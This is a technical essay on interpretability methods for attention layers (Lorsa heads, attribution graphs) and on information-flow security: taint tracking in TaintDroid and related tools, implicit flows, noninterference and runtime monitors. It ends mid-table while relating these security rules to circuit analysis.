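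A Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as the attention layer it replaces, and most of its heads are never active. Groups of 128 heads share their query and key weights because giving each head its own much smaller set hurt performance. He and colleagues acknowledge that this sharing makes it uncertain whether the heads can be understood independently. Lorsa's errors resemble those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers, in direction and in which tokens they affect, so the two kinds of dictionary may miss much the same information.

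Early attempts to find Lorsa heads that build on one another's output through queries or keys failed. The Aunt Sally prompt depends on such a connection, because one group of heads prepares the key that another group uses. The ICLR 2026 version of He and colleagues' paper reports clear circuits in a toy transformer with sparse replacements throughout, but a toy transformer is a much easier case.

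As with transcoders, matching outputs does not guarantee the same mechanism. Two heads with different attention patterns can give the same output if the tokens they attend to contain the same information, so researchers still have to test an explanation of a Lorsa head's attention by intervening on the original model.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, to which He belongs, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls *complete replacement models*. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced a public tool that draws such attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with Lorsa heads as nodes next to the transcoder features. Selecting a head shows the query and key features that contribute most to its attention, both separately and in pairs.

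The graph is "complete" in the sense that it has learned units for both attention and MLPs, though these units may not reconstruct everything. The announcement gives no fidelity figures, but *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports some for the same combination in a chess model. The average length of the error was below 30 percent of the length of the true output in every layer, and the replacements explained more than 60 percent of the variance. Lorsa did worst in the middle layers. The error figure looks better than the variance figure partly because a constant part of the output adds to its length but not to its variance, so a replacement can get that part right and still miss much of what changes from token to token.

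Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces that add up to the original weights, rather than imitating the attention layer with new heads. Each attention score is then a sum over pairs of query and key pieces, and a piece can span several heads. Removing a single query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them.

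Another query piece was active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually affected the output only when the verb followed a word such as "it" or "there", as in "it is". After "she" or "they", no key piece matched it, so it rarely had an effect. A list of active query features would include this piece in both cases, so finding out when it matters requires checking which keys it pairs with.

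### Merging queries and keys in one node

Researchers who include attention in a circuit must also decide whether to treat a head's query and key inputs as one node or two. In July 2026, Sheng and Fu tested this choice in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and extracted circuits with query and key nodes either merged or separate.

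The choice made little difference to the main measure, the share of available nodes that the circuit included. That share changed by at most 0.024, and the three training conditions kept the same order by circuit size. But this result concerns only size. In the Aunt Sally circuit, a merged node could contain both the first-name features and the title features without showing which belong to the query and which to the key.

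The method of breaking ties had a far larger effect. Sheng and Fu selected the ten most connected attention heads in an ordinary model and in one with 75 percent of its weights set to zero. The two sets shared 67 percent of their combined heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the selection rule broke ties by list order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 3 percent. In a separate analysis without ties at the cut-off, the overlap was 0.6 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for heads chosen at random.

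## How taint tracking treats code it cannot observe

Taint tracking is a computer security technique for following chosen data through a running program. Suppose a phone app has permission to read the user's location and to use the internet. You can't tell from these permissions whether the app sends the location to anyone. A taint tracker attaches a label to the location when the app reads it, copies the label to every value the app computes from the location, and checks for the label whenever the app sends data.

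A *source* is a point where data receives its label, and a *sink* is a point where the tracker checks for labels. Between them, *propagation rules* determine which labels the result of each operation gets. *Dynamic Taint Tracking in Managed Runtimes* (Livshits, 2012) describes two main uses of taint tracking. For privacy, the sources supply secrets, and the sinks are points where data leaves the device. To prevent attacks on websites, the sources supply untrusted text, and the sinks are places where that text could do harm, such as a database query.

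### A label in a five-line program

The following program reads a latitude of 47 degrees and sends a number computed from it.

| Line | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `a = readLatitude()` | a is 47 | location |
| `b = 3` | b is 3 | none |
| `c = a * b` | c is 141 | location |
| `a = b` | a is 3 | none |
| `send(c)` | 141 leaves the phone | the tracker reports "location" |

In the third line, the result gets the labels of both inputs:

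label(c) = label(a) ∪ label(b)

In the fourth line, `a` loses its label because the program overwrites the latitude with a constant. A search of the outgoing data for "47" would find nothing, but the tracker still reports the leak.

*Under-tainting* means failing to label data that the source influenced. If c had no label in this program, the tracker would miss a leak. *Over-tainting* means labelling data that the source did not influence. If a kept its label after the fourth line, sending a would cause a false alarm. Over-tainting can spread until so much data carries a label that the reports are useless.

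Now suppose the third line is `c = scale(a, b)`, and `scale` is *uninstrumented code*, meaning that it runs without the instructions the tracker adds to propagate labels. The tracker can observe the arguments and the result but not the steps in between, so it needs another way to choose a label for `c`.

### What TaintDroid tracks

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) built a tracker into the Android phone system. Android apps consisted mainly of bytecode, which a program called an interpreter carries out instruction by instruction. *TaintDroid* changed the interpreter to store a 32-bit tag next to each variable, with one bit for each kind of private data. Constants get an empty tag, copies keep the original's tag, and the result of an arithmetic operation gets the union of its inputs' tags.

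A value read from an array gets the tags of both the array and the index. Suppose a program capitalizes letters with a lookup table. If it looks up a private "a" and gets "A", the result reveals the private letter even though the table contains nothing private.

Each array has only one tag, to save memory. If an app stores a private number in one element and a public number in another, the public number is also tagged private when the app reads it back. Each file and each message between apps also has only one tag. This made the private tag spread widely from the IMSI, a number that identifies a mobile subscriber. The IMSI contains country and network codes that Android includes in many messages as settings, and each of these messages was then tagged private as a whole. Enck and colleagues turned off tracking of the IMSI for their study of apps.

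TaintDroid follows data that a program copies or computes with, but not influence that passes through which branch the program takes.

### Native code and the union rule

Bytecode can call native code, which is compiled directly for the processor and bypasses the interpreter. TaintDroid lets this code run unmonitored and updates the tags when it returns. The update must correctly tag the return value and every outside variable that the native code changed.

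Android 2.1 had 185 native methods that worked directly with the interpreter's internal data. Enck and colleagues inspected these by hand and found that only five needed special treatment, including one that copies arrays. Another 2,844 methods used the Java Native Interface (JNI), the standard way to call native code from Java. For these they used a general rule:

label(return value) = union of the labels of all arguments

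The rule gives the right label for `scale(a, b)`. If the function ignored `a` and returned only `b`, the rule would over-taint `c`, but it would not miss a leak.

Labelling a function's return value with the union of its arguments' labels can miss a leak when the function has side effects. Suppose `copy(a, box)` stores the latitude from `a` in an object called `box` and returns nothing. The rule has no return value to label, so `box` stays unlabelled, and the app can later read the latitude from it and send it. A function can also keep data in its own memory. If an app calls `store(a)` and later `c = fetch()`, the second call has no arguments, so the union is empty and `c` is unlabelled. TaintDroid has this gap for a type of buffer that keeps its data in native memory. Enck and colleagues logged reads and writes that used this type of buffer and saw few.

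Of the 2,844 JNI methods, 913 used no objects. Enck and colleagues count these as covered by the rule, though some could still have the `store` and `fetch` problem. The other 1,931 may contain flows that the rule misses. The researchers wrote *method profiles* for some of these as needed, for example for methods that convert between characters and bytes. A method profile is a list of pairs such as "from the first argument to the second".

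They also changed Android so that apps could load only the native libraries that came with the system. In early 2010, fewer than 4 percent of 1,100 popular free apps included a native library of their own, so the restriction affected few apps at the time.

### What 30 apps sent

About a third of the 1,100 apps requested internet access together with access to location, camera or microphone. Enck and colleagues picked 30 of these at random and used them by hand for a little over 100 minutes in total. The apps opened 1,130 network connections, and TaintDroid flagged 105 of them. The researchers judged 37 of the flagged connections clearly legitimate, mostly because a map service needs the user's location, and the other 68 came from 20 apps.

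Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers without asking for consent. Seven sent the phone's unique device number to their own servers without disclosing this in a licence agreement. An eighth sent only a hash (a scrambled version) of the number. TaintDroid flagged this too, because the hash depends on the number, but the researchers did not count it as a violation. A label shows that private data influenced a message, but people have to judge whether that is a problem.

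Enck and colleagues compared the flags with recorded network traffic and found no false alarms. They could not check for missed leaks in the same way because they lacked the apps' source code. The study is therefore strong evidence that at least 20 apps handled private data suspiciously, but weaker evidence that the other ten did not.

TaintDroid slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14 percent and used 4.4 percent more memory. Sending messages between apps took 27 percent longer. In a longer article with the same title, Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) reported a processor overhead of 32 percent. They also reported that a second study in 2012 found a similar share of apps misusing private data.

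### Four ways to handle an unobserved call

TaintDroid's union rule assumes that taint passes from every argument to the return value and nowhere else. A tracker could also assume that taint passes everywhere or that it passes nowhere, use a summary of each function, or add tracking to the libraries.

| Treatment | A case it gets right | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing passes | A function uses the latitude to draw a map and always returns 0 | `scale(a, b)` returns a number without the location label |
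| Assume everything passes | `copy(a, box)` labels `box` | The map function's constant 0 gets the location label |
| Write a summary | The summary of `copy` lists a flow from a to `box` and no others | A new version of `copy` also writes to a log, but nobody updates the summary |
| Instrument the libraries | A Java library function joins two pieces of text | The library function calls native code |

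If a taint tracker assumes that no taint passes through a function it cannot observe, it takes almost no computation and never adds a false label, but a single call can remove a real one. If it assumes instead that taint does pass through, it must label every object the function could have changed, including objects that its arguments refer to, in order to catch every flow. In a large program, this can be most of the data.

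Summaries can be more exact, but their accuracy depends on the people who write them. Livshits formally describes a tracker as a set of sources, sinks, summaries and *sanitizers*, which are functions that make dangerous text safe. In this system, a function can change labels only as its summary specifies. Livshits shows that the labels always follow the summaries, but not that the summaries match what the functions do.

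Whether a sanitizer should remove a label also depends on where the data goes next. In the web language PHP, one function makes text safe to display on a page, while another makes it safe to include in a system command. If the summary of the first function removed every label, an attacker's text could reach a system command without a warning. Companies have to keep thousands of such judgements up to date as software changes. *Inference for ever-changing policy of taint analysis* (2024) describes a partly automated way to do this at industrial scale, and notes that a practical, fully automated method remains elusive.

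Phosphor, a tracker for Java that Jonathan Bell and Gail Kaiser presented in 2014, takes the fourth approach. It rewrites the bytecode of the program and Java's standard libraries so that both carry labels. When a library function joins two strings, the labels follow the actual operations, so nobody has to write a summary of the function. But native methods contain no bytecode to rewrite, so the tracker still needs a rule for them.

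Trackers that work on machine code can also instrument native libraries, but they often make programs run much more slowly. Galea and Kroening (2020), in *The Taint Rabbit*, measured Dytan, an older tool that lets users define their own kinds of label, and found that programs took 237 times as long to run. With their own tool, the same benchmarks took 1.7 times as long. Their tool is faster partly because it keeps an uninstrumented copy of each block of code and runs that copy when none of the block's data carries a label.

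At this level, the tracker needs a rule for each processor instruction instead of for each library function. These rules are also summaries, because the tracker cannot observe what happens inside the processor.

### Learning rules by flipping bits

Even simple instructions can be hard to summarize. The instruction AND compares two numbers bit by bit and returns 1 wherever both bits are 1. If one number is a constant 0, the result is always 0 and should have no label. If the constant is all ones, the result equals the other number and should keep its labels. Chua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *One Engine To Serve ’em All*, found that two established trackers used the same rule in both cases and so over-tainted the result in the first.

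Their tool, TaintInduce, learns rules from experiments. It runs an instruction on a starting state, flips one input bit, runs the instruction again and records which output bits changed. It repeats this for every input bit and many starting states. An algorithm then looks for a short logical condition describing when each input bit influences each output bit.

In its exact mode, the tool applies a rule only to states it has tested. This avoids false labels but can miss real influence in untested states. By default, it instead generalizes to untested states by choosing the simplest condition. Chua and colleagues trained the rules on 100 random states per instruction and tested them on 1,000 others. The rules never added a false label for 412 of the 550 x86 instructions that their emulator could run, but on AArch64 this was true of only 190 out of 377.

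One of the failures was a rule for addition that made the influence of one bit on the next depend on bits 6, 11, 17 and 21 of the other number. Carries only move upwards, so these higher bits cannot affect the two low bits. The condition fitted the 100 training states by coincidence.

These scores count only false labels, so a rule that never labelled anything would get a perfect score. Chua and colleagues therefore also ran the tool on recordings of 26 known attacks, totalling more than 7 million instructions. In 24 of them, the labels reached the points the attacker had exploited. The other two attacks involved indirect influence, which the tool is designed not to track. On ordinary programs, the learned rules matched three handwritten trackers on at least 93 percent of instructions, and most of the differences came from errors in the handwritten rules.

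Flipping one bit at a time can also miss joint influence. Suppose an attacker controls both inputs of an AND, and both are currently 0. The attacker can change the result to 1 by setting both inputs to 1, but flipping either one alone leaves the result at 0, so neither seems to have any influence.

### Proving that a rule is correct

In *SoK*, Yan and Yin let all the labelled bits vary together. They describe each instruction and its rule as logical formulas, then use an automated solver to search for counterexamples. The rule under-taints if two inputs differ only in their labelled bits but produce different values in an output bit that the rule leaves unlabelled. It over-taints if it labels an output bit that stays the same for every choice of the labelled input bits. If the solver proves that neither kind of counterexample exists, the rule is exact for numbers of the length tested.

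A small addition shows how much rules can differ. In the four-bit number 001?, the question mark is a labelled bit. Adding 0001 gives 0011 if the labelled bit is 0 and 0100 if it is 1, so the three lowest bits of the result depend on that bit.

| Rule for addition | Bits that get a label (marked 1) |
|---|---|
| Only the same position | 0001 |
| The same position and all higher ones | 1111 |
| The rule that Yan and Yin verified | 0111 |

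The last rule adds the numbers twice, once with every labelled bit set to 0 and once with every labelled bit set to 1. It labels each position where the two sums differ and each position labelled in either input. Yan and Yin proved that the rule is exact for numbers of any length. They also compared their rules with those of 19 earlier systems and found that the tracker libdft missed carries because it used a position-by-position rule by default.

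A tracker can implement a correct rule wrongly. Yan and Yin ran more than 600,000 test programs on their own tracker and found errors in the rules for AND and addition. The code that computed the labels ran after the instruction, which had already overwritten one of its inputs with the result.

Exact rules for single instructions also don't guarantee exact results for a whole program. Suppose a labelled bit is 0 or 1 and a program multiplies it by 3. The result is 00 or 11 in binary, so both bits get a label, but the labels don't record that the two bits are always equal. If the program multiplies by 3 again, the rule must also allow for 01 and 10, so it labels all four bits of the result. The true result is 0000 or 1001, so the two middle bits are labelled even though they never change. If none of the rules under-taint, combining them won't cause under-tainting, but over-tainting can build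 up.

Verified rules can still greatly reduce over-tainting. After Yan and Yin typed a labelled `ls` command in Linux, their tracker labelled 350 bytes of memory, while an older tool, TEMU, labelled 34,923. Their tracker also found labels that TEMU had missed on the address of the next instruction, and the researchers confirmed many of these as correct. The proofs cover integer instructions but not most floating-point ones, and they depend on an accurate model of the processor. They also don't settle what a tracker should do when a program uses labelled data as a memory address.

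### Stating what an analysis ignores

A large program may depend on code nobody can inspect, and proofs for instructions don't show how to analyze such a program. Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, has the same problem. A static analysis is *sound* if its result covers everything the program could do. In *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues wrote that every realistic tool they knew of for analyzing whole programs deliberately broke this requirement somewhere.

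"Sound" also has a second meaning. As Smaragdakis (2016) explains, people usually call an analysis of a running program sound if it warns only of true bugs. Chua and colleagues use the word this way, for rules that never add a false label, whereas Yan and Yin use it for rules that never miss a real one.

Livshits and colleagues call an analysis *soundy* if it covers all possible behaviour of most language features but deliberately ignores a few specific ones. For example, the JavaScript function `eval` runs text as code. If an analysis can't determine the text in advance, it may assume that `eval` does nothing. Assuming that `eval` could do anything would be safer, but the results would often be too vague to use and too large to compute. Analyses of Java often ignore native code for the same reason.

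Livshits and colleagues accept that analyses ignore some language features, but they object to how researchers report this. Papers often mention an ignored feature only in passing, and readers may conclude that the analysis covers everything. Livshits and colleagues ask researchers to name the features they ignore, explain the general consequences, and measure the effect on the programs they test. One way to measure the effect is to run the programs and check whether the analysis predicted what happened.

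Readers need to know how much programs use an ignored feature, as well as its name. An analysis may be "sound except for `eval`", but few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` entirely. An analysis of the programming tool Eclipse that ignored reflection, which lets Java programs choose code by name while they run, would probably miss most of the program. Livshits and colleagues asked experts for a reliable survey of how often C and C++ programs use features that analyses commonly ignore, and none could point to one.

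In lecture slides, Smaragdakis calls the next step *empirical soundness*, which means measuring how much an analysis misses and trying to bring that close to zero. Researchers can then compare two incomplete analyses instead of calling both unsound.

TaintDroid meets part of this standard. Enck and colleagues disclose that their union rule covers 913 of 2,844 JNI methods, but this figure counts methods in Android's source code, not calls that apps make. The gap may have mattered little if the 30 apps rarely called the other 1,931 methods, but TaintDroid could have missed many leaks if the apps regularly passed private data through even one of them.

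## How information-flow tracking treats influence through branches

Even a taint tracker with an exact rule for every instruction can lose a secret completely. Suppose h is a secret that is either 1 or 0, and l is public:

`if h = 1 then l := 1 else l := 0`

Afterwards `l` equals `h`, although the program never copied `h` or computed anything from it. Both assignments store constants, which have no label, so `l` has none either. This is an *implicit flow*, whereas an assignment such as `l := h` is an *explicit flow*.

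A loop can copy larger values in the same way. If an app has read a latitude `a` of 47 degrees, these two lines leave 47 in `copy`:

`copy := 0`

`while copy < a do copy := copy + 1`

TaintDroid, which doesn't follow influence through branches, would let the app send `copy` without a report.

The distinction comes from *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977). In their definition, an implicit flow from x to y occurs when x affects whether a statement moves some value into y. An obvious fix is to give every variable the program assigns inside a branch the label of the branch's condition. In the first example, l then gets h's label whichever branch the program takes.

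### Branches that the program does not take

The repair works there because the program assigns l whichever way it goes. Denning and Denning also give a harder example, in which x is 0 or 1:

`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

If x is 0, the program sets y to 0 inside the branch, and y gets a label. If x is 1, the program skips the branch, so y keeps its earlier value of 1 and has no label. Yet y equals x in both cases. Anyone who knows the program can infer from the unlabelled 1 that the assignment did not happen, and therefore that x is 1.

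With a second branch, the label can disappear in both cases. Russo and Sabelfeld (2010), in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, discuss this program:

`public := 1; temp := 0`

`if secret = 1 then temp := 1`

`if temp ≠ 1 then public := 0`

| | secret is 1 | secret is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| After the first branch | temp is 1, with a label | temp is 0, without a label |
| After the second branch | public is still 1, without a label | public is 0, without a label |

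When the secret is 0, the second condition depends on `temp`, which has no label because the program never assigned it inside the first branch. The result is an exact copy of the secret with no label.

Russo and Sabelfeld proved that no better rule for the executed instructions can solve this without a cost elsewhere. Take a monitor that bases its decisions only on the instructions a run executes, and suppose it never interferes with a program that a standard static analysis can certify as harmless. Let the program above end by outputting `public`, and compare it with two altered versions:

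- Delete the assignment in the second branch. This version always outputs 1, so it is harmless and the monitor must allow it. When the secret is 1, the original executes exactly the same instructions, so the monitor must also allow the original to output 1.
- Delete the assignment in the first branch instead. This version always outputs 0 and is harmless too. When the secret is 0, the original again executes the same instructions, so the monitor must allow it to output 0.

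The monitor therefore lets the original program output its secret. To prevent this, a monitor has to either interfere with some harmless programs or examine code that the program doesn't run.

### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed *noninterference* as an exact standard for the absence of influence. As SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, describes it, one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other part later receives as output. For a program with secret and public inputs, this means

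output(s) = output(s′) whenever the inputs s and s′ have the same public values

where the outputs are the public ones. The program that sets l to 1 or 0 violates noninterference if it then outputs l. A program that sets l to 1 on both sides of the branch satisfies it.

Noninterference is a property of pairs of runs, so observing one run can't establish it. Many tools guarantee a slightly weaker version that ignores what someone could learn from whether the program finishes.

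No procedure can decide for every program whether a forbidden flow can occur. Denning and Denning show this with a statement of the form `if f(x) halts then y := 0`. A procedure that could always tell whether x influences y here would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. They therefore ask the simpler question of which flows a program's text specifies, instead of what the program can do.

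In their method, the programmer declares a security class for each variable, and the compiler checks the program before it runs. For an assignment, the highest class on the right must not exceed the class of the variable on the left. For a branch or loop, the compiler checks that

highest class in the condition ≤ lowest class of any variable assigned inside

This covers every side of the branch, including those a particular run would skip. If h is secret and l is public, the first example fails because secret is higher than public. Flow from public to secret is allowed. For example, the compiler certifies a sample program from the paper in which a public flag determines whether to add a confidential number to a confidential total.

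The method never certifies an insecure program, but it rejects some secure ones. For example, if information must not flow from z to y, it rejects

`if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z`

although no run can ever reach the assignment.

### The program-counter label

Later tools usually check branches with a *program-counter label*, or pc. A processor's program counter holds the address of the next instruction, and its label records what someone could learn from knowing which statement is running. The rules are

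inside a branch: pc = previous pc ∪ label(condition)

for an assignment x := e: label(x) = pc ∪ label(e)

where the branches rejoin: pc = previous pc

For the first example, they give the following labels:

| Point in the program | pc | Label of l |
|---|---|---|
| Before the branch | none | none |
| Inside either side, before the assignment | secret | none |
| After `l := 1` or `l := 0` | secret | secret |
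| After the sides rejoin | none | secret |

If l must always be public, as in Denning and Denning's system, the tool rejects the assignment. A *flow-sensitive* tool lets labels change and rejects the program only if it later outputs l. It can accept `secret := 0; if secret = 1 then public := 1` because the first assignment replaces the secret with a constant.

A static analysis applies these rules to both sides of every branch. Russo and Sabelfeld describe a hybrid monitor that does part of this while the program runs. When the program branches on a secret, the monitor also scans the side not taken and labels every variable that side could have assigned. In the two-branch leak, `temp` and `public` then both get labels whatever the secret is.

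The hybrid monitor can also be less strict than static analysis. Suppose a public condition determines whether a program outputs a secret or 0. Static analysis rejects the program, but the monitor allows the runs that output 0.

The pc rule still over-taints. If both sides of a secret branch contain `l := 1`, the rule labels `l` secret even though its value reveals nothing about the secret.

### False alarms and lost labels

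King, Hicks and colleagues (2008), in *Implicit Flows*, measured how often the pc rule causes false alarms in practice. They ran a static analyzer for Java on three methods of logging in to a server and three cryptographic functions, with data such as passwords and encryption keys labelled as secret. They then checked by hand whether the code path behind each alarm could occur.

The analyzer raised 887 alarms, of which 162 were real leaks and 725 were false. All the false alarms involved implicit flows, but so did 145 of the real leaks. A tool that ignored branches would have avoided every false alarm but missed 89 percent of the real leaks.

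| Cause | Alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit flows | 17 | 0 |
| Ordinary branches | 46 | 14 |
| Five common runtime errors | 757 | 706 |

Most of the false alarms came from errors that could not happen. In Java, almost any line can fail, for instance because an object is missing or an array index is too large. If a failure is possible after a branch on a secret, a crash could reveal which side the program took, so the analyzer must raise an alarm unless it can rule the failure out. In one function that prepares an encryption key, it flagged nearly every line, and King and colleagues had to check by hand that none of those lines could fail.

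These figures don't mean that implicit flows are usually harmless, because ordinary branches produced 32 real leaks and only 14 false alarms. Many of the real leaks were minor, though. One revealed only that the size of the encrypted output depends on the size of the input. King and colleagues counted an alarm as false whenever they could not confirm that its path was possible, so the false-alarm count may be somewhat too high.

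A dynamic tracker follows only what happens in a run, so it doesn't report every error that might have occurred. But it can still label far more data than is useful. Hough and Bell (2021) review two examples from debugging in *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships*. One tool, designed to find the setting responsible for a configuration error, flagged almost every setting when it followed branches strictly. Another, designed to find the inputs that had caused a failure, marked almost all of the roughly 15 million inputs in one application.

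Ignoring branches discards many labels. Clause, Li and Orso (2007), in *Dytan*, labelled the web pages that Firefox loaded and a file that gzip compressed, then counted the labelled bytes in memory at the end. Ignoring branches reduced the count by 20 to almost 45 percent. This shows how many labels depend on branches, but not how many of those labels are useful, because Clause and colleagues had no independent record of which bytes the input had influenced. Tracking explicit flows alone made gzip run about 30 times slower than normal, and following branches as well made it run about 50 times slower than normal.

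Whether the extra labels are worthwhile depends partly on who wrote the program. A careless programmer may leak little through branches, but an attacker who knows that a tracker ignores branches can deliberately leak data through them. In *Noninterference in Expressive Low-Level Languages*, Aldous (2017) argues that some users, such as military bases, should accept false alarms and pay experts to examine them. For such users, Aldous developed a static analysis of Android bytecode that guarantees noninterference apart from what termination reveals, even when the code has exceptions and calls between methods.

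### Propagating labels through only some branches

One compromise is to follow only the branches that reveal a lot about a value. If a program enters a branch with the condition `x = 43`, we know x exactly, so a constant assigned there can reveal as much as a copy of x. The condition `x > 0` reveals much less. According to Hough and Bell, one earlier method follows only strict equality tests. Another, DTA++ by Min Gyung Kang and colleagues, looks for paths that only a single input value can reach. It finds them with symbolic execution, which represents inputs as unknowns and collects the conditions that lead to each path.

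Hough and Bell argue that even when the right branches are chosen, a label may apply to too much of the code that follows. Under the usual rule, the pc label lasts until the first point that every path from the branch must pass through. They illustrate the problem with a short method that copies text and turns each plus sign into a space. Suppose each character of "Hello+World" is labeled with its position, counting from 0. The output space should have label 5, because it comes from the plus sign, and the "W" after it should have only label 6.

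A tracker that ignores branches gives the space no label, because the program writes it as a constant. A tracker that follows only the branch for plus signs correctly gives the space label 5, the plus sign's label, but it also gives that label to every character of "World". This happens because the method contains another branch that stops with an error if the input already has a space. Because of this exit, the paths don't all meet again until the end of the method, so the tracker keeps applying the plus sign's label to the rest of the text.

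The Conflux propagation rules apply a condition's label to less code and add a heuristic for loops. Their designers compared them with other propagation rules on a benchmark built from widely used Java programs. Conflux had the highest F1 score on 43 of 48 tests. The F1 score combines the share of assigned labels that were correct with the share of correct labels that the tracker assigned.

This is good evidence that narrower rules help with tasks like debugging, but it doesn't guarantee security, because a tracker can have a high F1 score and still miss the one flow an attacker uses. The correct labels also depend on the task. Hough and Bell call data over-tainted when its label records a relationship that isn't useful for the application, even if some influence exists.

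Another approach measures the influence instead of only labelling it. McCamant and Ernst (2008), in *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity*, treat the program as a network and calculate the maximum number of bits that could pass from its secret inputs to its public outputs in the observed runs. A single comparison such as `x > y` can reveal at most one bit. This separates large leaks from small ones, but Hough and Bell doubt that small flows are what makes over-tainting a problem. The assignment `y := x % 2` also passes only one bit of x, and people still expect a tracker to label y.

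### Stopping the program before a leak

Some monitors keep the guarantee but stop some harmless programs before they finish. Under the *no-sensitive-upgrade* rule, a monitor stops the program before it changes a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. In the two-branch leak, the program stops at `temp := 1` if the secret is 1, and finishes and outputs 0 if the secret is 0. Someone can still learn the secret from whether the program finishes, so the guarantee doesn't cover that channel.

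The rule also stops harmless programs such as

`y := 1; if x = 1 then y := 0; y := 1; output y`

This program always outputs 1, but the monitor stops it when x is 1. *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) avoids this with a third label, *partially leaked*, for a value that would have been public if the program had taken the other side of the branch. A program may continue with such a value and overwrite it, as this one does, but the monitor stops any program that branches on the value.

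The methods handle the two-branch leak as follows:

| Monitor | secret is 1 | secret is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only what the program assigns | outputs 1 | outputs 0 |
| No-sensitive-upgrade | stops at the first assignment to temp | outputs 0 |
| Partially leaked label | stops at the second branch | outputs 0 |
| Hybrid | labels the output | labels the output |

Austin and Flanagan proved that their monitor completes every run that the no-sensitive-upgrade rule completes. It still stops some harmless runs, as Russo and Sabelfeld's result implies it must. Programmers can prevent a stop by marking a value as private before the program branches on it. The value then has the same label whichever side of the earlier branch the program took. Austin and Flanagan also describe how to add these marks automatically, by collecting the places where test runs would have stopped.

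### Branches as data flow in hardware

In a circuit of logic gates, a choice between two values doesn't have to involve a path not taken. A component called a multiplexer receives both values and a bit s that selects one:

out = (s AND a) OR ((NOT s) AND b)

The circuit uses h for s, 1 for a and 0 for b to set l to 1 if h is 1 and to 0 otherwise. The condition is now an ordinary input, so the implicit flow has become explicit.

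*Gate-level tracking*, which Mohit Tiwari and colleagues introduced in 2009, adds a label bit to every wire and extra logic to every gate. An AND gate with inputs p and q uses the rule

label(out) = (label(p) AND label(q)) OR (label(p) AND q) OR (label(q) AND p)

A labelled input therefore affects the output's label only if the other input is 1 or also has a label. In the multiplexer, the first AND gate combines the labelled h with 1, so its output has a label. The second combines the labelled NOT h with a constant 0, so its output is always 0 and has no label. The OR gate passes on the first label, so l has a label whether h is 1 or 0.

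The same reasoning applies to an assignment that a program might skip. In `y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`, the multiplexer selects between the old value 1 and the new value 0. Both values are present in every run, so y always gets a label.

These rules can be more exact than the pc label. If a and b are both 0, neither AND gate passes a label on, so the output correctly has none. But if both are 1, the output gets a label it shouldn't have, because the labels don't record that exactly one of h and NOT h is 1. A single rule for the whole multiplexer, which labels the output only if a and b differ, would avoid this error.

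Gate-level tracking still has this difficulty on an ordinary processor. The program counter is a physical register, and a jump that depends on a secret labels that register. Everything the processor does next may get the same label. Tiwari and colleagues therefore designed a processor without ordinary conditional jumps. It goes through the instructions on both sides of a branch, and the condition determines which of them take effect.

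### What a tracker that ignores branches guarantees

Trackers such as TaintDroid don't guarantee noninterference, but they do guarantee something. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit Secrecy*, define it by separating a program's data from its control flow. Take one run and write down only the assignments and outputs it executed, leaving out the conditions. This gives a straight-line program, which can start from any input. Let f(s) be its public outputs when it starts from input s. The original program satisfies *explicit secrecy* if, for every run,

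f(s) = f(s′) whenever s and s′ have the same public values

This is the noninterference condition, but applied to the straight-line program with the branch decisions already made. Neither property implies the other:

| Program | Noninterference | Explicit secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| `if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 2; output l` | violated | satisfied |
| `if h = 0 then output h else output 0` | satisfied | violated |

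One straight-line version of the first program is `l := 1; output l`. It outputs 1 for every h, so explicit secrecy holds, although the full program reveals whether h is 0. The second program always outputs 0, so it reveals nothing. But one of its straight-line versions is `output h`, which depends on the secret because the condition h = 0 is gone, so explicit secrecy fails. Taint trackers likewise miss the leak in the first program and raise a false alarm on the second when h is 0.

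Schoepe and colleagues proved that if a run finishes without an alarm from a basic taint tracker, the program satisfies explicit secrecy for that run. They proved similar results for a taint tracker for machine code and for a static analysis. These proofs cover simplified versions of the methods in widely used tools, not the tools' full code.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a tracker can be too cautious about explicit flows. The program `output h − h` always outputs 0 and satisfies explicit secrecy, but a simple tracker labels the result because h appears in the calculation.

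The guarantee also depends on where the designer draws the line between data and control. In C, the expression `x ? y : z` equals y if x is true and z otherwise. A designer can treat it as a calculation with three inputs, which makes the flow from a secret x to the result explicit, or as a branch, which doesn't. If everything counts as control, every program satisfies explicit secrecy, and if everything counts as data, explicit secrecy becomes a form of noninterference.

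Schoepe and colleagues also proved, for the simple language in their examples, that the outputs of a program satisfying explicit secrecy reveal nothing about a secret beyond what the outcomes of the branches reveal. Those outcomes can still reveal the whole secret. For example, the loop that counts up to the latitude satisfies explicit secrecy because each of its straight-line versions adds 1 a fixed number of times, yet it outputs exactly 47.

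## Which information-flow rules carry over to circuit analysis

Taint tracking and circuit analysis both follow influence through a computation, and both need assumptions about the parts they don't track. Three common omissions in an attribution graph each have a fairly close counterpart in a program.

| Omission in the graph | Counterpart in a program | What the graph assumes | Safer rule from security |
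|---|---|---|---|
| Error node | Uninstrumented function | The error depends on no feature | It may depend on everything before it |
| Fixed attention pattern | Ignored branch condition | Where a head looks is given | Count the condition as an input |
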